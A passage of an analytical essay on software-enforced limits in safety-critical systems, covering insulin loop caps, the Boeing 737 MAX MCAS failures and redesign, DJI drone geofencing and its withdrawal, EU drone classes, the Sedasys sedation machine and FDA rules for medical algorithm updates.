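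AndroidAPS ties some of these freedoms to evidence. Users progress through a series of objectives, and at first the app only suggests changes for them to carry out. Later it can reduce insulin by itself, then adjust it in both directions, and it can order boluses only from the ninth objective. Some settings also depend on the glucose sensor. The setting that allows boluses at any hour is unavailable with the first FreeStyle Libre sensor, because a failed one might repeat old readings indefinitely, and the software could keep dosing for a rise in glucose that had already ended.

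The multiples of 3 and 4 have therefore lasted partly because, once software could dose through boluses, users who wanted faster control had little reason to raise the cap on the basal rate. Commercial pressure played no part, because the people who wanted looser limits were also the ones who would suffer if the limits were wrong.

### A flight-control function with four times the authority

The tail of an airliner has two surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Pilots move the elevator, a hinged flap, by pushing or pulling the control column. The elevator is attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing that can also tilt. Pilots tilt, or "trim", the stabilizer so they don't have to hold the column against a constant force. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevator, so that even pulling the column all the way back doesn't raise the nose.

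In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 with larger engines instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the engines had to sit further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one manoeuvre required for certification, pilots felt the control column go slack when its resistance should have changed smoothly. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.

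The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It isn't clear that this limit was a capability cap in the strict sense, because Boeing may have needed no more. But it had the effect of one, since an error of that size left the pilots plenty of control.

In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions and raised its maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the same correction needs a larger movement. KNKT, the Indonesian agency that investigated the first crash, citing Boeing, reports that the limit at high speed hardly changed. The fourfold increase therefore applied mainly to slow flight, which includes the minutes after take-off.

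Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose. It used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, and the pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column. The version on the 737 MAX took its data from one sensor at a time, could activate repeatedly, and did not stop when the pilot pulled back.

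The committee and Boeing disagree about how openly the company disclosed the change. Boeing says it told regulators repeatedly, and that staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observed the expanded MCAS during test flights. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe it. Both accounts may be true, since the committee also found that information about MCAS reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. Boeing's chief engineer for the programme told the committee that he approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate more than once.

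### What Boeing did not reassess

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how much protection the system needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the KNKT report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing did not have to carry out a more rigorous analysis under that rating. The rating also did not require a second sensor.

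Boeing kept the rating when it increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. According to KNKT, the company's engineers tried the full movement at low speed in a simulator, rated it only "minor", and considered the older high-speed tests still valid. However, Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the same investigation found Boeing had considered only three seconds of MCAS movement, up to 0.81 degrees. At that rate, the full 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. The two accounts may refer to different entries in Boeing's assessment.

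In both accounts, the more important omission is that Boeing assessed only single activations of MCAS, not repeated ones in which the system activates again after the pilot corrects it. The company's engineers had seen something similar on a test flight in June 2016, when MCAS kept countering a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a review meeting two days later, participants slightly changed the angle at which MCAS triggered and concluded that a faulty sensor reading required no redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that it had judged repeated activation to be "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation".

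That judgement holds only if pilots fully reverse every activation. If MCAS tilts the stabilizer by *a* degrees each time and the pilot trims back by *r* degrees, the error after *n* rounds is *n*(*a* − *r*). If the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees after each movement of 2.5 degrees, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of position after three rounds, which is more than MCAS could move it in one activation.

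Boeing also relied on pilots to recognise an unintended activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they train for, and to respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that it had given the finding to the FAA.

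### How the activations added up

The FAA (2020) explains the flaw that let MCAS activate repeatedly. MCAS reset whenever the pilot pressed and released the electric trim switch, however briefly, even if the pilot was using the switch to correct MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Flight recorder data published by KNKT show that in one sequence, the captain had trimmed the stabilizer to 6.19 units. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS ran for six seconds and moved it down to 4.67. He trimmed for a total of eight seconds and restored it to 6.27. Five seconds later MCAS ran for seven seconds, and this time he trimmed for six and got back only to 5.59. He could correct any single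 activation in this sequence, but he had to correct every one while dealing with other warnings.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In later simulator tests, investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated four times in the minutes before the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people.

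The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, and landed safely. A crew that diagnosed the fault correctly could therefore stop it, but the crew of flight 610 did not identify it as a runaway stabilizer. They faced several warnings at once, including a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and neither their manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual on the same day that Boeing approved the system's larger authority. The committee concluded that the company wanted to avoid additional training, which would have raised the cost of the aircraft.

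The main difference from an insulin overdose is that the pilots had to work out which of several procedures applied. A patient with low glucose needs to eat, whatever the cause. The pilots also had less time.

### The redesign

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after more than 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor should no longer set it off. Two further changes deal with what happens if it still activates by mistake.

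MCAS can now activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack. It cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value, so pressing and releasing the trim switch no longer restarts it.

The other change limits the position of the stabilizer. According to the FAA, every command in the original design moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands accumulated, as boluses do. The new software stops at a point that leaves the elevator enough movement for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch. This limit is closer to oref0's cap on the basal rate, which stays the same however often the software repeats an order. The pilots can respond by pulling back on the column, which they would do anyway, and the aircraft's safety no longer depends on how quickly they complete a checklist.

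Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a trade analysis, argues that correct rules for resetting MCAS would have been enough to make it safe, and that the other changes were meant to cover even remote possibilities. This is plausible for the two crashes, because both involved repeated activations. But it assumes that pilots can handle one full activation amid a series of false warnings, a combination Boeing had never tested. A limit on position also provides protection if that assumption is wrong.

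Neither limit helps if the flight control computer fails and sends stabilizer commands that MCAS never calculated. In a review, the FAA and Boeing found an extremely unlikely failure of this kind that would have required the crew to act in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and shuts off erroneous stabilizer commands.

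## Limits on where a machine may go: drone geofencing

A geofence is a geographic boundary, set in software, that a vehicle either warns about or will not cross. The caps on insulin and stabilizer movement depend on the state of the patient or the aircraft. A drone's geofence also depends on a map, so somebody has to decide which places are dangerous and keep the map current.

The best-documented geofence belonged to DJI, a Chinese company. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cites an estimate that DJI controls 90% of the global consumer drone market. DJI introduced the geofence voluntarily in 2013. It says that consumer drones were new, formal rules were sparse, and it wanted to stop owners from straying into restricted airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings. DJI later argued that rules were no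 longer sparse.

DJI expanded its geofencing after one of its Phantom drones crashed on the White House grounds on 26 January 2015. Within two days it was disabling flights over Washington, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (2015). That November, Fortune (2015) reported that a larger, mandatory update would reach DJI's drones in the United States and Europe from December. DJI's rival 3D Robotics launched its own geofence the same week. Smaller manufacturers supported the idea in principle but had not fully built it into their products.

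### What the drone did at a boundary

A DJI drone would not take off inside a restricted zone. If it reached the edge of a zone from outside, it slowed down and hovered. If it got in anyway, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it only sideways during the descent.

Around airports, the geofence also limited altitude. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes an inner circle where the drone could not fly. Outside the circle, a ceiling began at 20 m and rose at 15 degrees, out to a distance of a mile. At a distance *d* from the circle, the ceiling was about 20 m + *d* × tan 15°, or 74 m when *d* was 200 m. US rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet (122 m). The ceiling passed that height about 380 m from the circle, so further out it restrained only pilots who were already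 flying above the usual limit.

DJI used four kinds of zone, and most of them did not stop anyone for long.

| Zone | What happened | How an owner could fly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message appeared in the app | No further step |
| Enhanced warning | A message appeared and the app held the drone back | Override it in the app |
| Authorization | The app blocked the flight | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
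| Restricted | The app blocked the flight | Apply to DJI for an unlock |

Owners could verify an account with a phone number and a credit card, so anyone willing to be identified could fly in an authorization zone. That made these zones closer to access restrictions than to capability caps. Only the restricted zones were full capability caps, and DJI would lift even those for an owner who could document permission from the FAA.

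Every part of this system was an enforced cap, which worked only if the software had the drone's location and a current map. Temporary restrictions, such as those around wildfires, were the weakest part because the drone needed an internet connection before take-off to receive them. On 9 January 2025, while DJI's no-fly zones were still in force in the United States, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft inside a temporary restricted area over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The aircraft landed safely with a 3-by-6-inch hole in its left wing.

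### A map that did not match the law

DJI based its airport zones on Annex 14, the airport standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. This let DJI use one template worldwide, but each country defines its own airspace, and DJI concedes that the template did not always match official FAA data. The rules also varied by user. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* quotes an FAA notice of October 2015 under which hobbyists did not have to consider airspace classes if they followed other guidance, including notifying the airport and its control tower.

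AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, evaluated DJI's geofencing system with a group of airport executives and found that it over-protected some areas, with no benefit to safety, and under-protected others. Until October 2018 the zones were all circles, but the airspace that matters at an airport lies mostly along the runway approaches. DJI then added "bow tie" shapes to cover those approaches, and polygons around other sensitive sites. Wallace and colleagues found that the zones around three heliports in downtown Tampa only warned pilots and were not necessarily centred on the helipads.

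Because of the mismatch, pilots with official permission had to ask twice. The FAA's automated system, Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), can approve a flight near an airport instantly, but the pilot then had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) says this could take hours or days, and emergency services had to wait too. According to Japan Today, DJI processed more than a million unlock requests in 2024. Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, said staff had to review each one individually.

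In a 2019 presentation, *Assessing sUAS Operator Flight Behavior & Potential Interference with Aviation Operations*, Robbins and Wallace proposed that each LAANC approval carry a code to unlock the drone for the approved area. The pilot would have applied only once, and the cap would have adjusted automatically to match what the law allowed. This would presumably have required cooperation from both the FAA and DJI. In January 2025, DJI was still describing two separate applications.

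### Whether the zones kept drones out

The best evidence comes from two field studies in Florida in 2018, both led by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The researchers used AeroScope, a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and logs the drone's position. They did not recruit or influence any pilots, so the data show how owners flew on their own.

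*On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) reports the results from Daytona Beach. Over 13 days in May, the receiver logged 192 flights, 190 of them with a usable position. All took place inside a DJI zone, with more than 85% in the lower-level warning zones, 7.4% in authorization zones and 6.3% in restricted zones. The researchers concluded that zones were "relatively ineffective at preventing or deterring operators from flying" unless the zone restricted the flight.

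The earlier study, in Tampa, shows a sharper contrast. In 19 days the receiver recorded 258 usable detections from 77 drones:

- 227 detections (88%) fell inside at least one warning zone.
- 129 (50%) fell inside enhanced warning zones, where the pilot had to dismiss a message to continue.
- 2 fell inside authorization zones.
- None fell inside restricted zones.

Some of the flights were dangerous. At Daytona Beach, one drone was at 90 feet and within a quarter of a nautical mile of a runway's approach path, seconds after an aircraft had probably descended through the same height. The researchers also compared the flights with the FAA's facility maps, which divide the airspace near an airport into squares and set a maximum height for routine drone approvals in each. Of 177 flights inside the mapped squares, 38 exceeded the maximum. Those limits were not yet binding at Daytona Beach, but they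 are a reasonable guide to risk, and DJI's zones had not prevented these flights.

These results suggest that locks work and warnings don't, but they probably overstate the difference. The receiver could not record pilots who read a warning and decided not to fly, so the number of people deterred is unknown. The low counts in the locked zones may also have a cause other than the locks. Nearly half of the Daytona Beach flights took place in residential areas, and many others started from places such as parking lots. Few people live or park on an airfield, so one would expect few flights there even without a lock. Neither study estimated how many there would have been.

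In Daytona Beach, 12 of the 190 flights (6.3%) were inside zones that should have blocked them. AOPA reports that DJI's software may have prevented two of the drones detected near the airport from flying. Wallace could not explain the others and told AOPA, "At this point, we just don't know." Some pilots may have had permission to unlock the zones, which the researchers did not check. The samples were also small and local, and Daytona Beach has waterways and a racetrack that attract pilots. AeroScope could not detect drones from manufacturers other than DJI.

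### From lock to warning

DJI withdrew the locks in stages. In January 2024 it changed the system in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. The rest of the EU followed in January 2025, and the United States on the 13th of that month. DJI began the change in its remaining markets on 17 November 2025 and planned to close the unlock service by early 2026. The restricted zones became enhanced warning zones, the kind that pilots had ignored in about half of the Tampa detections.

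DJI titled its account of the change "An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool" and maintains that the system had always been educational. That is hard to reconcile with a system that could block takeoff, or with DJI's own earlier description of zones that "prohibit flight". Its other reasons are stronger. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it does not require geofencing. Official maps and approval systems now exist, and DJI says its locks were delaying emergency services on lifesaving work.

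The mismatch with official airspace explains why DJI replaced its airport template with FAA data, but not why it removed the lock at the same time. DJI could have changed the data and kept the lock, and automatic unlock codes would have dealt with most of the delay. That leaves the argument about responsibility and, probably, the cost of being the only company to keep a lock. DroneXL (2025) reports that DJI said cost savings were not a primary consideration. But three months after the US change, Welsh described the volume of unlock requests as "really hard to handle", and the same report noted that no other manufacturer was enabling geofencing.

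Many observers suspected that DJI dropped geofencing for political reasons, since Washington was restricting its imports and considering a ban on its new products. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* argued that it made some sense for DJI to drop a voluntary feature that the US government no longer seemed to appreciate. DJI denied any link. The order of events supports the denial, because DJI made the change in Europe a year before it did so anywhere else.

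DJI also relies on Remote ID, a US requirement that drones broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. It came into effect in early 2024 and, in DJI's view, gives the authorities the tools to enforce the rules. ASSURE, a research alliance of universities, cast doubt on this in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), the final report of the FAA-funded project A50. It found that receivers pick up the signal at about ten miles at most and that no consolidated network of them exists. Most flights last under 35 minutes, which leaves little time to find the pilot. In April 2025, only 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones had Remote ID equipment.

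Detection can work where someone pays for it. *Busy airspace*, a US Forest Service article (Avitt, 2026), reports that a team from the FBI and the sheriff's department made 49 detections and intercepts in a single day during the Los Angeles fires. The pilot who hit the firefighting aircraft received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a fine of $156,000, but only after the collision had happened. The Forest Service sorts such pilots into "criminal, careless or clueless". A fine is least likely to deter the clueless, who do not know that they are breaking a rule, whereas a lock would have stopped many of them.

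Brendan Schulman, who once held Welsh's job at DJI, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy with a potentially enormous impact". ASSURE expected more incursions around airports, heliports, prisons and other critical infrastructure, and into areas under temporary restrictions, because DJI drones are so numerous and its own sensors had already recorded flights near or over protected sites. One of those flights started at a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and crossed a federal prison and a county jail. DJI's locks were still in force at the time, so they did not stop all such flights.

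### Whether incursions rose

ASSURE's data end in November 2024, so they cannot be used to test the prediction. The nearest thing to a test is the FAA's count of drone sightings near airports. Reports are far more common in warm months, so it is more useful to compare the same quarters of different years.

The Debrief reports 327 sightings for January to March 2024 and 411 for the same months of 2025, a rise of about a quarter that coincided with the removal. Other figures weaken the case that the removal caused this rise. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 320 for January to March 2026, slightly fewer than in the same months before the removal. Second-quarter sightings were nearly flat, at 617 in 2025 and 601 in 2026. The last quarter of 2025 had 304, compared with 382 in the last quarter of 2019, when the locks were in place.

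These figures are evidence against a large and lasting increase near airports, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed in them. Sightings depend on what pilots notice and report, and many may not involve a drone at all. In June 2026, two airline crews reported drones near Newark and Kennedy airports, and one of them reported a collision, but investigators found no evidence for either report. Pilots can rarely tell who made a drone they glimpse, so the count includes both DJI's products and drones that never had a lock. The removal was also gradual, because owners had to connect the app and accept an update before their old zones disappeared.

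Other counts are also inconclusive. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* cites a survey in which 20% of crop-spraying operators reported an unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025, up from 16% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. The rise began before the US removal and did not speed up after it. The Forest Service counted a record 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, but 184 of them were at the two Los Angeles fires, which were already burning when DJI changed its software. The other 34 still exceed the earlier national average of about 18 a year (125 over seven years), but the increase was from a small base and more drones were in use.

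The FAA has funded a follow-up to the A50 project, called A83, with sensors at several urban sites. Its first annual summary, in ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, covers November 2024 to December 2025 and finds that most flights are low, slow and close to the pilot, and that a significant share exceed the heights on the FAA's facility maps. It reports no comparison of flights before and after the locks were removed. This comparison seems feasible, since A50 collected a year of Remote ID data while the locks were on. Researchers could return to the same sites and measure what share of DJI flights now enters the former restricted zones. Until someone does this, ASSURE's prediction is untested for prisons and other infrastructure, and only weakly tested for airports.

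DJI said in January 2025 that the change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures. Later European data will be hard to interpret because it will include flights that are poor evidence of how hobbyists respond to a warning on a screen. For example, *Drone threats pose growing problem for airports* (Benoit, 2025) describes drones that closed several Danish airports in September 2025, in what Denmark's prime minister called "hybrid attacks".

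### Limits that European law fixes

EU law also caps drones, but it relies mainly on properties that need no map. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, a manufacturer that wants to sell a drone for ordinary low-risk flying has to build it to one of several classes. The main ones are:

| Class | Maximum weight with payload | Maximum level speed | Height limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | under 250 g | 19 m/s | 120 m above take-off |
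| C1 | under 900 g, or under 80 joules transmitted to a person's head | 19 m/s | 120 m, or a limit the pilot can set |
| C2 | under 4 kg | none, but most need a mode limited to 3 m/s | 120 m, or a limit the pilot can set |
| C3 | under 25 kg | none | 120 m, or a limit the pilot can set |
| C4 | under 25 kg | none | none built in |

Lighter and slower drones may fly closer to people not involved in the flight. A C2 drone must normally stay 30 m away from them, but it may come as close as 5 m with its 3 m/s mode switched on. Class C4, intended mostly for model aircraft, caps autonomy instead of speed. These drones may not have automatic flight modes beyond basic stabilization and a fixed response to a lost radio link.

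The weight limit is intrinsic, and an inspector can check it with a kitchen scale. But a drone at C0's weight and speed limits can still cause harm, since it has about 45 joules of kinetic energy, some 150 times that of a Class I robot arm. Software usually enforces the speed and height limits, as it did DJI's no-fly zones, and the pilot of a C1 to C3 drone may be able to change the height setting. DJI ended its no-fly zones with an app update, but if it removed the speed limit from a C1 drone in the same way, the drone would no longer meet the requirements of its class, which only the EU can change.

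The EU requires drones in classes C1 to C3 to have a "geo-awareness" function, which loads official airspace data and alerts the pilot to a possible breach of airspace limits. The regulation does not require the drone to stop at the boundary, so DJI could replace its European geofencing locks with warnings and still comply.

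## Limits on the range of approved uses: sedation, medical algorithms and automated driving

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer or regulator allows a system to operate, such as a type of road, a range of speeds or a group of patients. It caps the system's generality, much as a no-fly zone limits where an aircraft can go. Often nobody has shown that the system would work well outside its domain, though it might.

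How firmly a domain limits a machine depends on whether the machine or its user checks the conditions. An automated car can measure its own speed and block automated driving above a set limit, which makes that limit an enforced cap. Other conditions appear only on the label, and users have to follow them. Those conditions limit the approved use but not what the machine can do. Many products have both kinds of condition.

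### A sedation machine for healthy adults

Sedasys was a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave patients propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or down the throat. Propofol acts and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, and its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. With Sedasys, a gastroenterologist and a nurse without that training could give it.

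In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the machine only for those two procedures and only for adults in the two healthiest classes on the scale that anaesthesiologists use to rate patients (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*, 2013). Sedation could be minimal to moderate, so the patient would still respond to a voice or a touch.

The clinician entered a dose rate. The machine worked out a loading dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the rate entered, within these limits:

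- The initial maintenance rate could be at most 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the top of the range on propofol's label.
- The clinician had to wait three minutes between increases in the rate.
- Extra doses of 0.25 mg per kilogram, meant for moments of discomfort, had to be at least 90 seconds apart.
- The machine gave no propofol unless oxygen was available.

Sedasys also prompted the patient to squeeze a handset and limited increases in the drug's rate based on the response. If oxygen or breathing began to fall, it paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If they fell further, it stopped the drug until the clinician restarted it. The software could therefore lower the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it, which was the more dangerous change.

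The extra doses were a weak point because, as with insulin boluses, the limit on the infusion rate did not limit the total dose. For an 80 kg patient, the maximum initial rate was 6 mg a minute, but a clinician who gave a 20 mg extra dose at every opportunity would add about 13 mg a minute. The FDA noted that only the 90-second lockout could prevent an extra dose. If the patient had stopped breathing, the machine warned the clinician but still allowed the dose. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol.

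Sedasys could not check the other conditions of its approved use. It had no way to determine whether a patient was in the approved health class or which procedure the doctor was about to perform.

### One trial, two decisions

The main trial, run at eight sites in 2007, randomly assigned 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to usual care, in which a nurse injected a sedative and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction. The main outcome combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. For example, an oxygen level five percentage points below the threshold for 20 seconds would score 100.

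| | Sedasys | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mean oxygen shortfall, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Mean oxygen shortfall, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Mean recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 min | 6.3 min |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 (2.4%) | 5 (1.0%) |

The colonoscopy result was statistically significant (p = 0.004) and remained so when the FDA excluded two sites with unusually high scores. The upper endoscopy result was not significant. The trial compared propofol given by the machine with different drugs given by hand, so it cannot separate the machine's effect from the drug's. It also did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthesiologist.

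Some of the 12 Sedasys patients in the last row of the table did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, since a simple test on the counts in that row gives a p-value of about 0.08, and the average time spent in deep sedation was about the same in both. But even a few cases of general anaesthesia mattered, because the people using the machine would not have been trained to rescue those patients.

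An advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. The FDA nevertheless told the company in February 2010 that it could not approve the machine. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved it that May, but the FDA formally refused it in October. The agency objected to the episodes of deep sedation and to the company's proposed training, which no clinical study had tested. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. Its concerns included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review.

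The company appealed but withdrew about two weeks before a panel was due to consider the appeal, according to the FDA's notice cancelling the hearing, *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). In May 2013 the FDA approved the machine, relying mainly on the same trial. The company had added a training course from an independent society of anaesthesia specialists and accepted a rule that someone trained in general anaesthesia must be on site and immediately available.

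The approved uses followed the evidence fairly closely. The panel had wanted to exclude patients over 70, but the FDA and the company agreed to limit use by health class instead. Only 18 of the 496 Sedasys patients had been in the third class, for people with severe disease, so the trial provided little evidence about them. The rule about on-site staff applied to the facility rather than the machine, and the FDA expected the company to write it into its contract with each hospital or clinic.

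The FDA also specified what evidence might lead it to remove that rule. In one study of 866 patients, trained users would have to respond to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure could keep the rule in place. Another study would enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing. Two such rescues would fail the study, as would one that resulted from poor training. This was a demanding test, since a true rate of one rescue per 1,000 patients would produce about seven.

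Neither study appears to have got far enough to settle the question. *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, lists the alarm study as terminated after 51 patients. By then, Johnson & Johnson was leaving the business.

### Why Sedasys left the market

Hospitals began to use Sedasys in the second half of 2014. Only four had it by May 2015, according to *Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015). Its maker announced the device's withdrawal in March 2016.

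The machine's safety record does not explain the withdrawal. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Ross, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes 2,677 patients at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle. None had a serious adverse event related to sedation, although two briefly needed ventilation with a mask. Recovery took an average of 31 minutes, against 45.6 for patients who had received the older drugs the year before. Several of the researchers had consulted for Sedasys, and a comparison with the previous year is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the results are consistent with those of the earlier randomised trial. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes a serious recall in May 2015 to disinfectants that had degraded the control unit's plastic, a problem unrelated to dosing.

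The Seattle data also show a limit of the label. About 1.4% of the patients (37 people) were in the third health class, outside the approved domain, and the machine had no way to detect this.

Several accounts blame the restrictions for the machine's failure. The review *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* gives three reasons: the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for quick procedures, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. The point about speed is convincing, because procedures in the early feasibility studies lasted under seven minutes on average, and a three-minute loading dose and a three-minute wait between increases would take up most of that time. The point about depth has less support from Seattle, where only four patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable because of too little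 sedation. But doctors who wanted their patients fully asleep would presumably not have chosen the machine.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary, gives the cause as a lack of demand. It cites professional opposition, the small number of permitted procedures and the inability to raise doses automatically, which it calls a concession to regulators. Neither of the last two points is fully persuasive. The permitted procedures were very common, and Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) estimated that 15 million people in the United States were candidates. Users seem to have been raising the dose themselves in the feasibility studies, years before the FDA's refusal, so the one-way control was probably part of the original design.

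Anaesthesiologists had lobbied against Sedasys for years. When approval began to look likely, their society stopped opposing it outright and pressed for restrictive guidelines instead. The opposition therefore helped produce the restrictions, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The on-site rule probably did the most commercial damage. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per use, while an anaesthesiologist could add up to $2,000 to the bill. A hospital with anaesthesia staff already on site could keep much of that saving, but a small endoscopy clinic would have had to pay someone to be available. Hospitals that already used the older drugs had no anaesthesiologist's fee to save. Their gain was faster recovery, which the hospital in Toledo, Ohio, expected would let it increase the number of procedures in each room from 15 a day to 17 or 18.

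In *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, Gapinski reports a more general explanation from a company spokesperson, who said the company wanted to concentrate on faster-growing products. The month before, it had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business. A company under less pressure might have waited longer than 18 months for sales to pick up.

The restriction was also hard to lift, because the larger of the two studies that might have lifted it required almost three times as many patients as Virginia Mason treated in a year. A product with only a few customers could not collect that evidence quickly, and the restriction was one reason the product had few customers.

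### Locked algorithms and planned updates

Sedasys followed fixed rules, but a device based on machine learning could in principle keep changing as it is used on new patients. The FDA has typically cleared such devices only with "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and do not change with use. The manufacturer can still train a better version, but a significant change has traditionally needed a new FDA submission.

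Locking caps learning so that the product on sale stays the same as the one the FDA reviewed, and the original test results still apply to it. But known weaknesses also last longer. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner and the software reads its images poorly, the problem will remain until the manufacturer has retrained the software and the FDA has cleared the new version.

Predetermined change control plans loosen this cap without removing it. The FDA first described them in a discussion paper on AI software, and Congress put them into law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer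 can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on adult brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version detects at least as many strokes as the last on a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. A version that passes could go straight to hospitals, but a version for children could not if the plan covered only adults. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that manufacturers must follow the plan exactly when updating their software and that any change outside it needs a new submission.

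The device can therefore improve, but only within limits set beforehand. This resembles the FDA's approach to Sedasys, where the conditions for lifting a restriction were also written down in advance. But the FDA would have judged the Sedasys studies itself, while under a change control plan the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. Much then depends on how good the tests are. In the stroke example, a new version could find more strokes overall but fewer in some small group of patients, and nobody would notice unless the plan required separate results for that group.

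### From 60 to 130 km/h

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road while the system is on, but must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system needs no human backup within the conditions it was designed for.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, was the first binding international regulation for Level 3 automation. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it in June 2020 with 42 votes in favour, none against and one abstention, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions*. It took effect on 22 January 2021. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the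 two directions of traffic, which in practice restricted their use to motorway traffic jams.

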